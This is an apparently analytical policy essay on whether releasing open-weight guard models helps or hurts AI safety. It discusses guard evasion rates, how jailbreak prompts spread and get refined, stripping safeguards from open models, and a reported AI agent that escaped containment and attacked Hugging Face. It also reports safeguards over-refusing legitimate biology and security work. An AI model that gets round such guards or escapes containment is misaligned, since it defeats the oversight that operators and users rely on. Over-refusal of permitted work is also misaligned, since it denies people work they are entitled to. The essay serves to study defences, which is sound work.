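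The underlying benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal*, comes from Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) at the companies LatchBio and American Wetware. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks and hid each threat in attached data, such as a protein sequence, so that nobody could spot it from the text of the request. The paper tests 16 configurations of commercial AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with all their safeguards running, but no published guards. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hidden threats, and nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than threats. Wintermute and colleagues don't regard every refusal of a legitimate task as a mistake, because some of the research could be misused and developers may reasonably choose to be strict.

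So closed safeguards fail on these tasks too, and the results give no reason to think a company would have been better protected with one. The results also have little bearing on premise 3, which concerns casual misusers, because someone who can disguise a dangerous sequence as crop research is not a casual misuser. The test does show that a biology firm that installed Llama Guard 4 might lose more than half of its ordinary work to false positives.

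### How many companies use them

The catch rates matter only if companies install the guards, and there is little public evidence that they do. Neither OpenAI nor ROOST appears to have published a count of the services that run gpt-oss-safeguard or an estimate of how much misuse it has prevented. Download counts would be a poor measure of adoption, since researchers, hobbyists and attackers download models too.

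Most of the public information is about efforts to encourage adoption. ROOST held a hackathon with OpenAI and Hugging Face in San Francisco in December 2025. ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes the new model as "the perfect catalyst" for its community of safety practitioners. In its review of the year, ROOST (2025) set a goal of "durable, widely adopted safety infrastructure" for 2026. In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written for gpt-oss-safeguard, which suggests that some developers wanted to use the model without writing their own rules.

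That work may be a bigger obstacle than the price. OpenAI says its guide is for machine-learning engineers, trust and safety engineers, programme managers, developers, and people who draft an organisation's content rules. A three-person homework company has perhaps one of these. It would also have to rent or buy a powerful chip to run the larger model, although the smaller model needs a less powerful one, and rival guards such as Shieldstral run on much cheaper hardware.

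Lenin and colleagues report that most commercial deployments already use guard models. This is encouraging because it suggests that companies see the need, but it also implies that fewer of them start without a guard and get the full benefit of a free one. To find out how much the release achieved, someone would have to ask adopters what they ran before, then sample the requests the new guard blocked and check how many the main model would have answered. A platform could do this with its own logs in an afternoon, but none seems to have published the result.

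### A false sense of security

Nolan warned in *Fortune* that companies might feel safer than they are, and that warning applies even if no attacker ever downloads the guard. A company that reads about a 90% catch rate may stop reviewing conversations by hand or offer its chatbot to younger children, and then find that the guard performs much worse on the company's own users.

A published guard can do much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten published guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he had newly assembled. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian dropped by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in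 training. The new prompts were also of a different kind, with many harmful requests presented as business or research, so prior exposure may explain only part of Qwen3Guard's drop.

A guard model's measured performance can depend heavily on the test. In Young's study, the Llama Guard models caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of the prompts they should have blocked, although the smallest Llama Guard 3 caught over 98% of dangerous medical questions. Most of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreaks collected from the internet, and Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful subjects rather than jailbreaks as such. Both results could be right, and a company that knew only one would badly misjudge its risk.

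Companies may also count on a second guard to catch what the first one misses. Karne tested all 21 pairings of seven monitors, including his four guards. In 15 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. When he held the overall false positive rate to 1%, no pair in which either monitor could block a request beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

Critics, like buyers, can misread test results. Cisco reports that its attacks on the two gpt-oss-safeguard models succeeded in 79% and 92% of longer conversations, but these figures don't measure how often the models catch harmful requests when they work as classifiers. Cisco used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against and Cisco itself notes is not their purpose, and tried to make them produce prohibited content. Cisco also sells a security product that it recommends in the same article.

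No study seems to have checked whether companies drop other precautions after they install a guard. Whether or not they do, the remedy takes little work. A company can run the guard on its own traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and have someone read a few hundred of its verdicts.

### Whose idea of safety

Thickstun feared that wide adoption would entrench OpenAI's view of safety. If thousands of services ran one company's guard, a subject the company considered too dangerous or a joke it considered hateful could disappear from all of them, and users would have no alternative service. This could happen even if the guard worked perfectly and no attacker got past it.

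ROOST answers that gpt-oss-safeguard lets organisations "self-determine and apply their own content policies". This is a strong answer for a company with a few clear rules. For example, a video game forum can ban posts about cheating and allow swearing, regardless of OpenAI's views on either.

The reply gets weaker as policies get longer. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies of increasing difficulty for each of 1,000 AI-generated conversations and asked models to name every rule the conversation broke. The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second had about 29, with exceptions and conditions, and the third had about 33, which used invented concepts so that models couldn't rely on what they had already learned about safety. Given the whole policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard named exactly the right rules in 38.6% of cases at the first level,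 2.0% at the second and 0.2% at the third.

Like OpenAI's test, this one gives no credit for near misses. GPT-5.5, a much more powerful model, scored only 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant exceptions, its scores rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. A company can get far better results by splitting up its policy, but it must then run the model about 29 times per conversation at the second level. Thickstun's concern is most serious at the third level, because the company's idea of harm there differs most from anything the model learned in training.

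LatchBio had a small version of this problem when it wrote its own biosecurity policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy allowed defensive work as long as it gave no meaningful help towards a weapon, but the model refused a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes. Its written reasoning described the purpose as defensive but concluded that such a specific design would be too helpful. The policy's wording left room for that stricter reading.

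Not every company will write its own rules. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers teenage-safety policies to save developers that effort, and many will presumably paste the text in unchanged. A hurried developer's own policy might be vaguer or harsher, but using the pasted text would mean that OpenAI had supplied both the model and the rules. Thickstun's objection applies more strongly to these default policies than to the weights. Companies could meet it by choosing among policies from several sources, which the model's design allows.

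## Whether skilled attackers and casual misusers stay separate

Even a guard model that works well and fits its owner's rules may not stop people for long. The homework company's pupil may copy a jailbreak that someone more skilled has posted online, or take his question to a system without a guard. If enough casual misusers do either, premise 4 fails and the gain from publishing the guard disappears.

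### How jailbreaks spread

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from 803 accounts. Of these, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. A few enthusiasts did much of the work of refining jailbreaks that anyone could then use.

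Using jailbreaks took little effort. A Reddit group for ChatGPT jailbreaks gained more than 12,000 members in six months, and from September 2023 most new jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts. One of these sites let users vote on which jailbreaks worked and listed the most popular first. Five of the best prompts succeeded 95% of the time on the ChatGPT models available then, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's "script kiddie" case, and it is why techniques that are already public get the top score for discoverability on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

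OpenAI responded with an update in November 2023, after which about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But slightly altered versions of the most effective prompts still succeeded in up to 86% of attempts. Separate filters helped very little. The three that Shen and colleagues tried lowered the success rate by two to nine percentage points.

Safeguards have improved a lot since 2023. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, which used mostly public techniques, suggest that copying such techniques still works on weakly defended services but works much less well on the best-defended ones. A small firm with a free safeguard and no security staff is more likely to be weakly defended.

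### How fast defenders catch up

People who copy a popular jailbreak are at a disadvantage because defenders can find it too. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023 with 19,650 harmless chatbot queries and trained a detector on the first month of data. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

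Piet and colleagues also built a version of the detector that retrained itself every week on its own labels for new prompts, with no further help from people. When they set the detector to block only one harmless prompt in a thousand, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled old ones. They say it fails against completely new kinds, for which they built a separate monitoring tool.

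Even the neglected detector still caught about 95% of jailbreaks after nine months, which supports premise 4. Someone who copies an old prompt from a website will usually get caught. But misusers don't pick prompts at random, and if a website lists the 5% that get through at the top, most copiers will use one that works. The votes in this study recorded which prompts worked on ChatGPT, not which ones got past the detector, so the results can't show how much such rankings would help misusers.

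The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and didn't design prompts to get past it. That assumption is much harder to defend for a published guard. One skilled person can practise on a private copy and post a prompt that works against many of the companies that run the same guard with similar settings.

Those companies may also stay vulnerable for longer, since each has to install any corrected version itself. They could retrain the guard every week, but a small firm probably sees too few attacks to learn much from them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, adding a rule about the new jailbreak to the policy may be quicker, if someone at the firm has heard of the jailbreak.

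### When the less determined copy

In the first case of the invented example, publication lowers total harm by 150 units because the guard cuts the less determined misusers' chance of success from 0.60 to 0.40. In a third case, these misusers copy others' methods, which keeps their chance of success at 0.58.

| Case | Group | N | H | p₀ | p₁ | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The less determined copy jailbreaks | Determined | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +50 |
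| | Less determined | 1,000 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −20 |
| | **Net** | | | | | **+30** |

The reduction shrinks from 200 units to 20, so publication now causes a net rise of 30.

It takes a great deal of copying to get this result. Suppose that anyone with a working copied method does as well as he would have done without the guard, and let *c* be the share of attempts that use such a method. The chance of success is then

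p₁ = 0.40 + 0.20 × c

For p₁ to reach 0.58, *c* has to be 0.9. The benefit and harm of publication are equal when *c* is 0.75.

The value of *c* depends on how many misusers hear about a jailbreak and how long it works. If half of them know of one that works for three weeks out of every twelve, *c* is 0.125, and publication still lowers harm by 125 units. If half of them know of one that nobody ever fixes, *c* is 0.5, and publication lowers harm by 50 units. With these numbers, copying alone turns the benefit into a loss only if nearly everyone has a working jailbreak nearly all the time. Copying seems much more likely to reduce the benefit than to reverse it, at least where companies update their guards.

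### Models without safeguards

A misuser doesn't need a jailbreak if he can find a model that never refuses. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, which ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Altered models that the newspaper tested with Alice, an AI safety group, answered requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

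The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and had downloaded those models 13 million times. These are his own counts, and one person may download dozens of models. Plenty of users also presumably want an uncensored model for fiction or security research. Even if only one download in a hundred were for misuse, that would be 130,000 downloads.

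Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that stripping a model of its safeguards used to take "a more informed and persistent actor" and has become much easier for the average person. People can skip even that step by downloading a model that someone more skilled has already altered. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But these offenders may be much more motivated than a bored teenager.

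How much a misuser loses by switching to an open model depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by counting the days since a closed model first reached the best open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days. The leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 reached at the start of September. The best American open model was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated the average lag at four months.

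The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Tighter American rules on renting out chips and measures to stop rivals from training on leading models' outputs could widen the gap, putting Chinese developers up to nine months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

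A lag of three to nine months protects only against requests that need the newest models. A teenager who wants abusive messages, or a scammer who wants a convincing email, could get them from last year's models. The misusers in premise 3 therefore lose the least by switching to an altered model. Even if every homework company and game forum ran a guard, anyone who knew where to find an altered model could still use it.

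Switching to another model also reduces the harm that publication does. If a determined attacker could get the same help from an altered open model, it matters little that the published weights helped him get past ChatGPT's safeguards. This doesn't apply to an attacker who needs something only the newest closed models can do, though an open model may be able to do it a few months later. On balance, switching probably reduces the benefit of publication more than the harm, because open models are good enough for most casual misuse but not for the most demanding attacks.

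Copying and switching can also together cancel the benefit when neither would alone. Suppose that in the first invented case, 100 of the 200 people whom the guard would have stopped copy a jailbreak, and 50 of the remaining 100 move to an unguarded model. The guard then prevents 50 units of harm, the same amount that publication adds.

Governments could try to restrict open models so that misusers can't turn to them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that in 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify such restrictions. The agency recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. Open models have become much more capable since then, but new restrictions wouldn't take back the altered models people already have.

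### What blocked offenders do

A misuser who could switch may not bother. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users "will not have the skill or incentive" to remove an open model's safeguards. Ready-made altered models have made the skill less important, but users still have to know these models exist, find one and get it running. The report also describes removing harmful models from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere.

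No study seems to have tracked what people do after a chatbot refuses them, so the closest evidence comes from crime research. Criminologists call it *displacement* when a measure that prevents crime in one place or form shifts it to another. The opposite, *diffusion of benefits*, happens when crime also falls in places or forms the measure didn't target.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 contained some evidence on displacement or diffusion. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each case was consistent with either (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Appendix A*). Across 574 such observations, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%.

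The 26% is the share of observations with any sign of displacement, however small, not the share of offenders who went elsewhere, so it can't go straight into the worked example. The more useful result is that, in the 13 studies that allowed the comparison, less crime moved to other places on average than the measure prevented.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* cites one from 1993 in which 91% of 33 studies found little or no displacement. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) examined police work concentrated on small areas and concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that diffusion appears more likely. The Center also gives an example outside street crime. New identity checks greatly reduced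 cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers who looked at a range of other crimes found no sign that the fraudsters had switched to them.

The research supports Trager most directly on motivation. Career criminals are more likely than opportunists to look for another target, and people who need money or drugs are more likely to do so than people acting on an emotion. The Center doubts that underage drinkers would go to another shop if the only one known to serve them stopped. The pupil who asks a forbidden question out of boredom is more like these drinkers than like a burglar.

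The comparison is weaker on opportunity. Offenders are most likely to move when another target is close by and familiar. On the internet, every target is close by, and someone who has used one chatbot can use most others. A drinker also has to find a willing shop each time, but a misuser who has downloaded an altered model can keep it. Moving to another model may be more like a change of target than a change of place, and Guerette and Bowers found changes of target more often, in 33% of observations compared with 23% for changes of place.

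Misuse that moved to a private computer would also be very hard to notice. The Center warns that studies may undercount offenders who move to places without data or to crimes that are difficult to detect, such as internet fraud. A company that counts the requests its guard blocks can't see what the pupil later types into a model at home.

The crime research is therefore good evidence against assuming that everyone who gets blocked will go elsewhere. It doesn't show whether a tenth or two-thirds of casual misusers would switch, and because switching is easy online, there is reason to expect more displacement than in most of the crime studies. A platform could study this by making its guard stricter for a random half of users and later asking both halves which other AI services they had used, though misusers might not answer honestly.

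### Defenders who went elsewhere

In July 2026, safeguards led Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, to switch AI models while investigating a break-in by autonomous AI agents. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attackers with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the story received even more attention than the attack.

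Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". In a Reuters report carried by CNA, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that a system that restricts legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". If attackers switch to other models and a safeguard blocks only legitimate users, it does harm without any benefit.

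The Hugging Face episode is solid evidence that safeguards can block defenders, but weak evidence that attackers avoid safeguards by moving to open models. When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model had driven the attack. The attacker turned out to be an agent built with OpenAI's technology that had escaped containment, so nobody had gone looking for a model without safeguards. Engineers at an AI company with its own servers are also about as well placed as anyone to switch models, so their quick move to GLM-5.2 is weak evidence of what a teenager would do. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

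The complaint also applies less to published guard models than to the closed services that refused Hugging Face. A company that runs its own guard can write a policy that lets its security staff analyse attack code and blocks requests for it from everyone else.

Critics of unrestricted access answer that closed services should make the same kind of distinction. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wanted developers to replace "a one-size-fits-all refusal layer" with controlled access to different capabilities. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, announcing five days after the disclosure that it had added the company to its trusted access programme. Developers have to check who is asking, because attackers have tricked models by claiming to do defensive work.

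Graded access would have helped Hugging Face most if it had been in place before the attack. A victim can't wait several days for approval, and a small hospital is less likely than a famous AI company to get a quick reply. Using GLM-5.2 also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own servers, which a hosted model wouldn't have done. The company therefore advises defenders to have their own capable model ready in advance.

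Delangue has also argued that open defensive systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The same difference in speed affects published guard models. If a hospital takes months to install a corrected guard, its users have months to copy any jailbreak that works on the old one.

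## Whether public scrutiny makes a safeguard stronger

Vasilios Mavroudis told Nolan that short-term pain leads to robust defences. Outsiders find weak points in a published safeguard, someone fixes them, and later versions are harder to get past. Even a hospital that takes months to install a fix ends up better protected than before, if the fix works.

The argument that public scrutiny strengthens safeguards doesn't need premise 1, that determined attackers succeed anyway. It could hold even if they mostly failed today, provided the later gain in security outweighed the early loss. It conflicts with premise 1 if "anyway" means that attackers will always succeed easily, because scrutiny then couldn't make a safeguard hard to get past. And if scrutiny does work, Trager's ceiling argument gets weaker with each improvement, since publishing the weights can raise attackers' success rate much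 more when that rate is low.

The argument that determined attackers succeed anyway is compatible with the argument that public scrutiny strengthens safeguards if both are about how much work a jailbreak takes. Suppose a jailbreak takes ten hours of expert work today and would take a thousand after several rounds of repair. A government would succeed in either case, but most lone attackers would succeed only before the repairs.

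The benefit of scrutiny also depends on how soon a safeguard is improved and how long the improved version stays in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication adds 30 units of harm a month until an improved version comes out, which then prevents 10 units a month. If the improvement takes six months, the early harm is 180 units, and companies have to use the new version for 18 months to offset it. Meta released three successors to Llama Guard within about two years, so one version may not last that long. The gain is larger if what people learn from one guard also improves its successors.

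### What could serve as the key

Computer-security experts often support openness with a rule from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, translates the second as saying that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". All the security has to come from the key, a secret that the sender and recipient share. The third principle is that the key must be easy to communicate, remember and change.

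Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume the enemy knows how their system works. They can follow it without publishing the design, but publication lets outsiders check whether they did. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park bring this debate to AI and note that security researchers have spent decades opposing the idea that hiding how a system works protects it.

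Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers because the key can be random and a nearly correct key is useless. A 56-bit key, the length used in the DES standard, has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and someone who knows how DES works still has to try them. Computers eventually became cheap enough to try them all, which is why modern keys are longer. A published guard model would satisfy the principle if the company running it held a comparable secret.

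A company using gpt-oss-safeguard would do best to keep its policy secret, since it can replace the policy in minutes. But the policy has to describe what the company wants to block, so the company can't choose it at random. Anyone can guess that a homework helper forbids bomb-making, and the terms of use may reveal the rest. Even inexact guesses help an attacker, because a prompt that gets past five different guesses at the policy will probably get past the real one.

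A company that publishes a safeguard model's weights can keep its threshold private or retrain the model privately, but many of the published model's mistakes will remain. Changing the training examples means training the model again. The company could also add a check that nobody outside knows about, but that relies on keeping a whole system secret, which Kerckhoffs warned against.

The weights of a closed guard are the closest thing it has to a key, since nobody could guess billions of numbers. But they make a poor key because they take weeks to replace and every verdict reveals a little about them. A good cipher reveals almost nothing about its key, however many messages the enemy intercepts.

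The comparison with ciphers has a more basic problem: an attacker who gets past a guard has found a harmful request that the guard wrongly judges harmless, not a secret. Such mistakes exist whether or not the company keeps anything hidden, so a guard model can't meet Kerckhoffs's standard in full. Petitcolas's broader lesson does apply to it: any secret may leak, so a system should depend on as few secrets as possible and be able to replace them easily. A policy that the company can edit without changing the weights fits this advice better than rules fixed in training.

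### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, noticed that two professions gave opposite advice about secrecy. Programmers said "there is no security through obscurity", while the military said "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he explains the difference with two variables. One is how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it helps defenders, by teaching them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it.

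Each variable can be high or low, which gives four cases. Swire wrote about computer networks and armies, but his categories also fit the different services that a published guard model affects.

| Swire's category | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Closest case for a published guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A service that had no guard before |
| Information sharing | High | High | A service that replaced a closed guard with the published one |
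| Military | High | Low | The publisher's own service, if it runs a close relative of the published guard |
| Public domain | Low | Low | A closed service with an unrelated guard |

ChatGPT fits the military case only loosely, because disclosure would probably give attackers moderate help. But OpenAI does resemble an army in that it knows who its engineers are and can order them to install a fix. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them and nobody can order them to act or reach them without also reaching attackers. All of this is true of the homework companies and game forums that might use a free guard.

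Swire estimates the help to attackers by looking at how close each attack is to a first attempt. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the same work, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but his friends will walk around it, and one of them may post its location on the internet. The defender can respond by digging several pits or moving them between attacks. How long secrecy protects him depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time, how well they share it, and how quickly he can change the defence.

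Attackers can try a closed guard many times if the service doesn't ban them. They learn little from each refusal, but UK AISI's automated method made up for that with hundreds of thousands of queries. Attackers can also share what they learn, as the jailbreak websites of 2023 did. The developer's main advantage is that it can retrain the guard or rewrite its policy between attacks. Strict monitoring also helps by limiting what attackers can learn from earlier attempts. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, summarizes Swire's similar view that secrecy achieves little when attackers can probe a system easily, but makes more sense when probing is difficult or impossible.

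In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list reply to Swire, Aitel (2004) objected that Swire misunderstood how people attack software. Attackers normally study a copy that they fully control, and can run and reset it as often as they like. Aitel named web applications as one of the few exceptions, because they run on someone else's computer. A closed guard is an exception for the same reason. Publishing its weights gives attackers their own copy, which they can attack as many times as they like with no penalty for failure.

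Swire thought secrecy suited surveillance better than most other defences. When someone falls into a pit, everyone learns where it is, but a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. An attacker can likewise fail to notice the rules a company uses to spot suspicious accounts. The company can keep those rules secret even if its guard is public, and an attacker who has practised on a copy of the guard won't have practised against them.

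Swire also questioned an assumption much like premise 1, often made by supporters of open source, that attackers already knew everything useful about a weakness and so disclosure couldn't help them. He compared this to the strongest form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, public or private. Programmers had told him that finding new flaws took a lot of work and expertise, so he doubted that attackers were so well informed. Aitel replied that the work was about as hard as its pay implied, which for most people who did it was somewhere between that of a petrol-station attendant and that of a first-year lawyer.

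Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, made a better point for Trager's side, which is that attackers need only enough of the information, not all of it. Swire agreed that if this is right, there is less reason for secrecy. But Shostack also thought it hard to know how well the underground market spreads information, or how much attackers learn from each attempt, and Swire accepted that the second is often hard to estimate. Swire's model therefore identifies what someone would have to measure before publishing a guard, but doesn't include the measurements.

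### When publication helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under ideal conditions it makes no difference whether a system is open or closed. The proof concerns software flaws in general. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from the chance that a particular flaw survives *t* hours of testing, which is

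e^(−Et)

where *E* is larger for flaws that are easier to find. A big program has many flaws, and testers tend to find the easy ones first. If they fix each flaw as they find it, the rate at which the remaining flaws cause failures is roughly

K / t

where *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate.

Suppose flaws take λ times as long to find without the source code. If everyone works without it, *t* hours of testing remove only as many flaws as *t*/λ hours would have with it. More flaws remain, but attackers also take λ times as long to find them. The two effects cancel, so the failure rate is again *K*/*t*. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

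The balance changes if a developer tests a guard with the weights, keeps them private for a while, and then publishes them. Attackers find flaws at a rate of *K*/(λ*t*) before publication, when they lack the weights, and *K*/*t* afterwards. If λ is 4, publication makes them four times as fast. By Anderson's formula, the rate returns to its old level once total testing reaches four times the developer's own. If the developer's staff put in 1,000 hours, outsiders have to add 3,000, and someone has to fix every flaw they find. These figures illustrate the short-term pain that Mavroudis describes. A guard that attracts many researchers might return to the old rate within weeks, while one that few people study might never do so.

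The formula assumes that flaws are independent, found at random and fixed at once. Anderson gives an example from banking where these assumptions failed. Special processors had protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Scrutiny exposed the weak design but didn't make the existing processors stronger.

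A very large number of rare flaws also favours attackers. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, which would take about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who spends a million hours has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found that same flaw. People can phrase a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways, so guard models may resemble this program more than ordinary software does.

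### Whether finding flaws leaves fewer of them

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted that the search for flaws made software much safer. He considers a researcher who finds a flaw and has to decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure leads to attacks even if a fix comes out the same day, because many users are slow to install it. Call the cost of these attacks *C*. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But with probability *p* a malicious person finds the same flaw and exploits it secretly, at a cost of *S*, before it becomes public and causes the usual harm. Disclosure therefore pays only if

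p × (S + C) > C

If public attacks would do 100 units of harm and secret ones 25, disclosing a flaw is better only when *p*, the probability that attackers would find the same flaw themselves, is above 0.8. If they would rarely find it, it is better not to disclose it.

Rescorla then searched a public database of software vulnerabilities for signs that people were running out of flaws to find. He couldn't rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant. Even on the assumptions most favourable to disclosure, he estimated that finding half of a program's flaws took roughly two and a half to three and a half years.

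Ozment, another Cambridge researcher, found more encouraging evidence. People reported fewer flaws in the OpenBSD operating system's older code as time passed, although a later study with more data found a slower decline. He also found evidence that people working independently discover the same flaws, which raises *p*.

Rescorla's doubt applies most clearly to poorly defended AI systems. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 imply that over six million of the combinations in its pool were universal jailbreaks, so fixing one would have made almost no difference. A better-defended system has fewer working jailbreaks, so each repair helps more. One repair can also block many jailbreaks if they resemble each other, as most of the new ones did in Piet and colleagues' data from 2023.

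Rescorla recognized that the calculation changes if a developer can fix a flaw without disclosing it. The developer of a closed service can often do that. With a published guard, anyone can run the old and new versions side by side and see which prompts only the old one lets through. Those prompts will still get past the guard at every company that hasn't updated.

He also limited his argument to routine reports of new flaws of a familiar kind. Research into new kinds of flaw, or into better defences, may well be worthwhile, and Mavroudis's argument is strongest for this research. Karne's finding that guards tend to miss indirect requests, for instance, is useful to anyone who trains a guard in future, unlike a single jailbreak posted online.

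### From a reported flaw to a repaired guard

Public scrutiny makes a safeguard stronger only if the people who find flaws report them, the developer can fix them, the fixes reach the companies that run the safeguard, and the fixes don't just move the flaws elsewhere.

OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard describes a community run by ROOST in which safety practitioners share test results. Attackers who find a flaw have no reason to take part, but academic researchers do because they get credit for their discoveries, and a developer can also pay for reports. But a report achieves nothing if the developer ignores it. Anderson recalls giving one vendor a grace period before he published a flaw, but the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. In another case, vendors told customers that published attacks were "not important", so the customers did nothing.

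A guard model is harder to fix precisely than ordinary software. A programmer can often find the faulty lines, change them and confirm that the flaw is gone. A guard model has no such lines to correct, so its developer retrains it on examples of requests it missed, which can also change how it classifies other requests. The developer can test for extra false positives, like those that followed Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report, but it is much harder to check whether the new version now misses harmful requests that nobody thought to test.

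After improving a guard, the developer still has to get companies to use the new version. A closed service can replace its guard for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight guard may not know who runs it, because anyone can download a copy without registering. The developer can announce a new version but can't withdraw the old one or the versions other people have retrained from it.

Companies may have good reasons to delay an update. Anderson cites research showing that customers can be right to do so if the update might stop a critical system from working. A company using a guard model may have chosen its threshold to suit the old version's scores, so a new version could block far more harmless requests until someone tests it and adjusts the threshold. The homework company might put this off until the summer holidays, and attackers could exploit the published flaw for most of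 the school year.

Editing a policy supplied at run time is a quicker way to fix a safeguard than retraining it. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, and a company that runs gpt-oss-safeguard can do the same. This works if the policy was unclear or incomplete, but it won't help much against a prompt that makes the model disregard its policy. Each new rule also makes the policy longer, which SafePyramid's results suggest will cause more mistakes.

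### Whether guards have become harder to beat

Mavroudis gave no example in *Fortune* of a guard model that had become stronger because outsiders could study its weights. Researchers have been able to examine Llama Guard since December 2023, yet Llama Guard 4 did no better than Llama Guard 3 in *RealGuard*'s tests. This is weak evidence against Mavroudis, because those tests measured how well the guards detect harmful content, not how well they resist deliberate attack. Meta may also have been trying to improve something else.

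Open release has helped indirectly. WildGuard's developers could compare their model with Llama Guard and publish one that did better. Studies such as Karne's depend on setting several guards to the same false-positive rate, which isn't possible with a service that returns only a verdict. So publication may improve the next team's guard even when the original developer never fixes its own.

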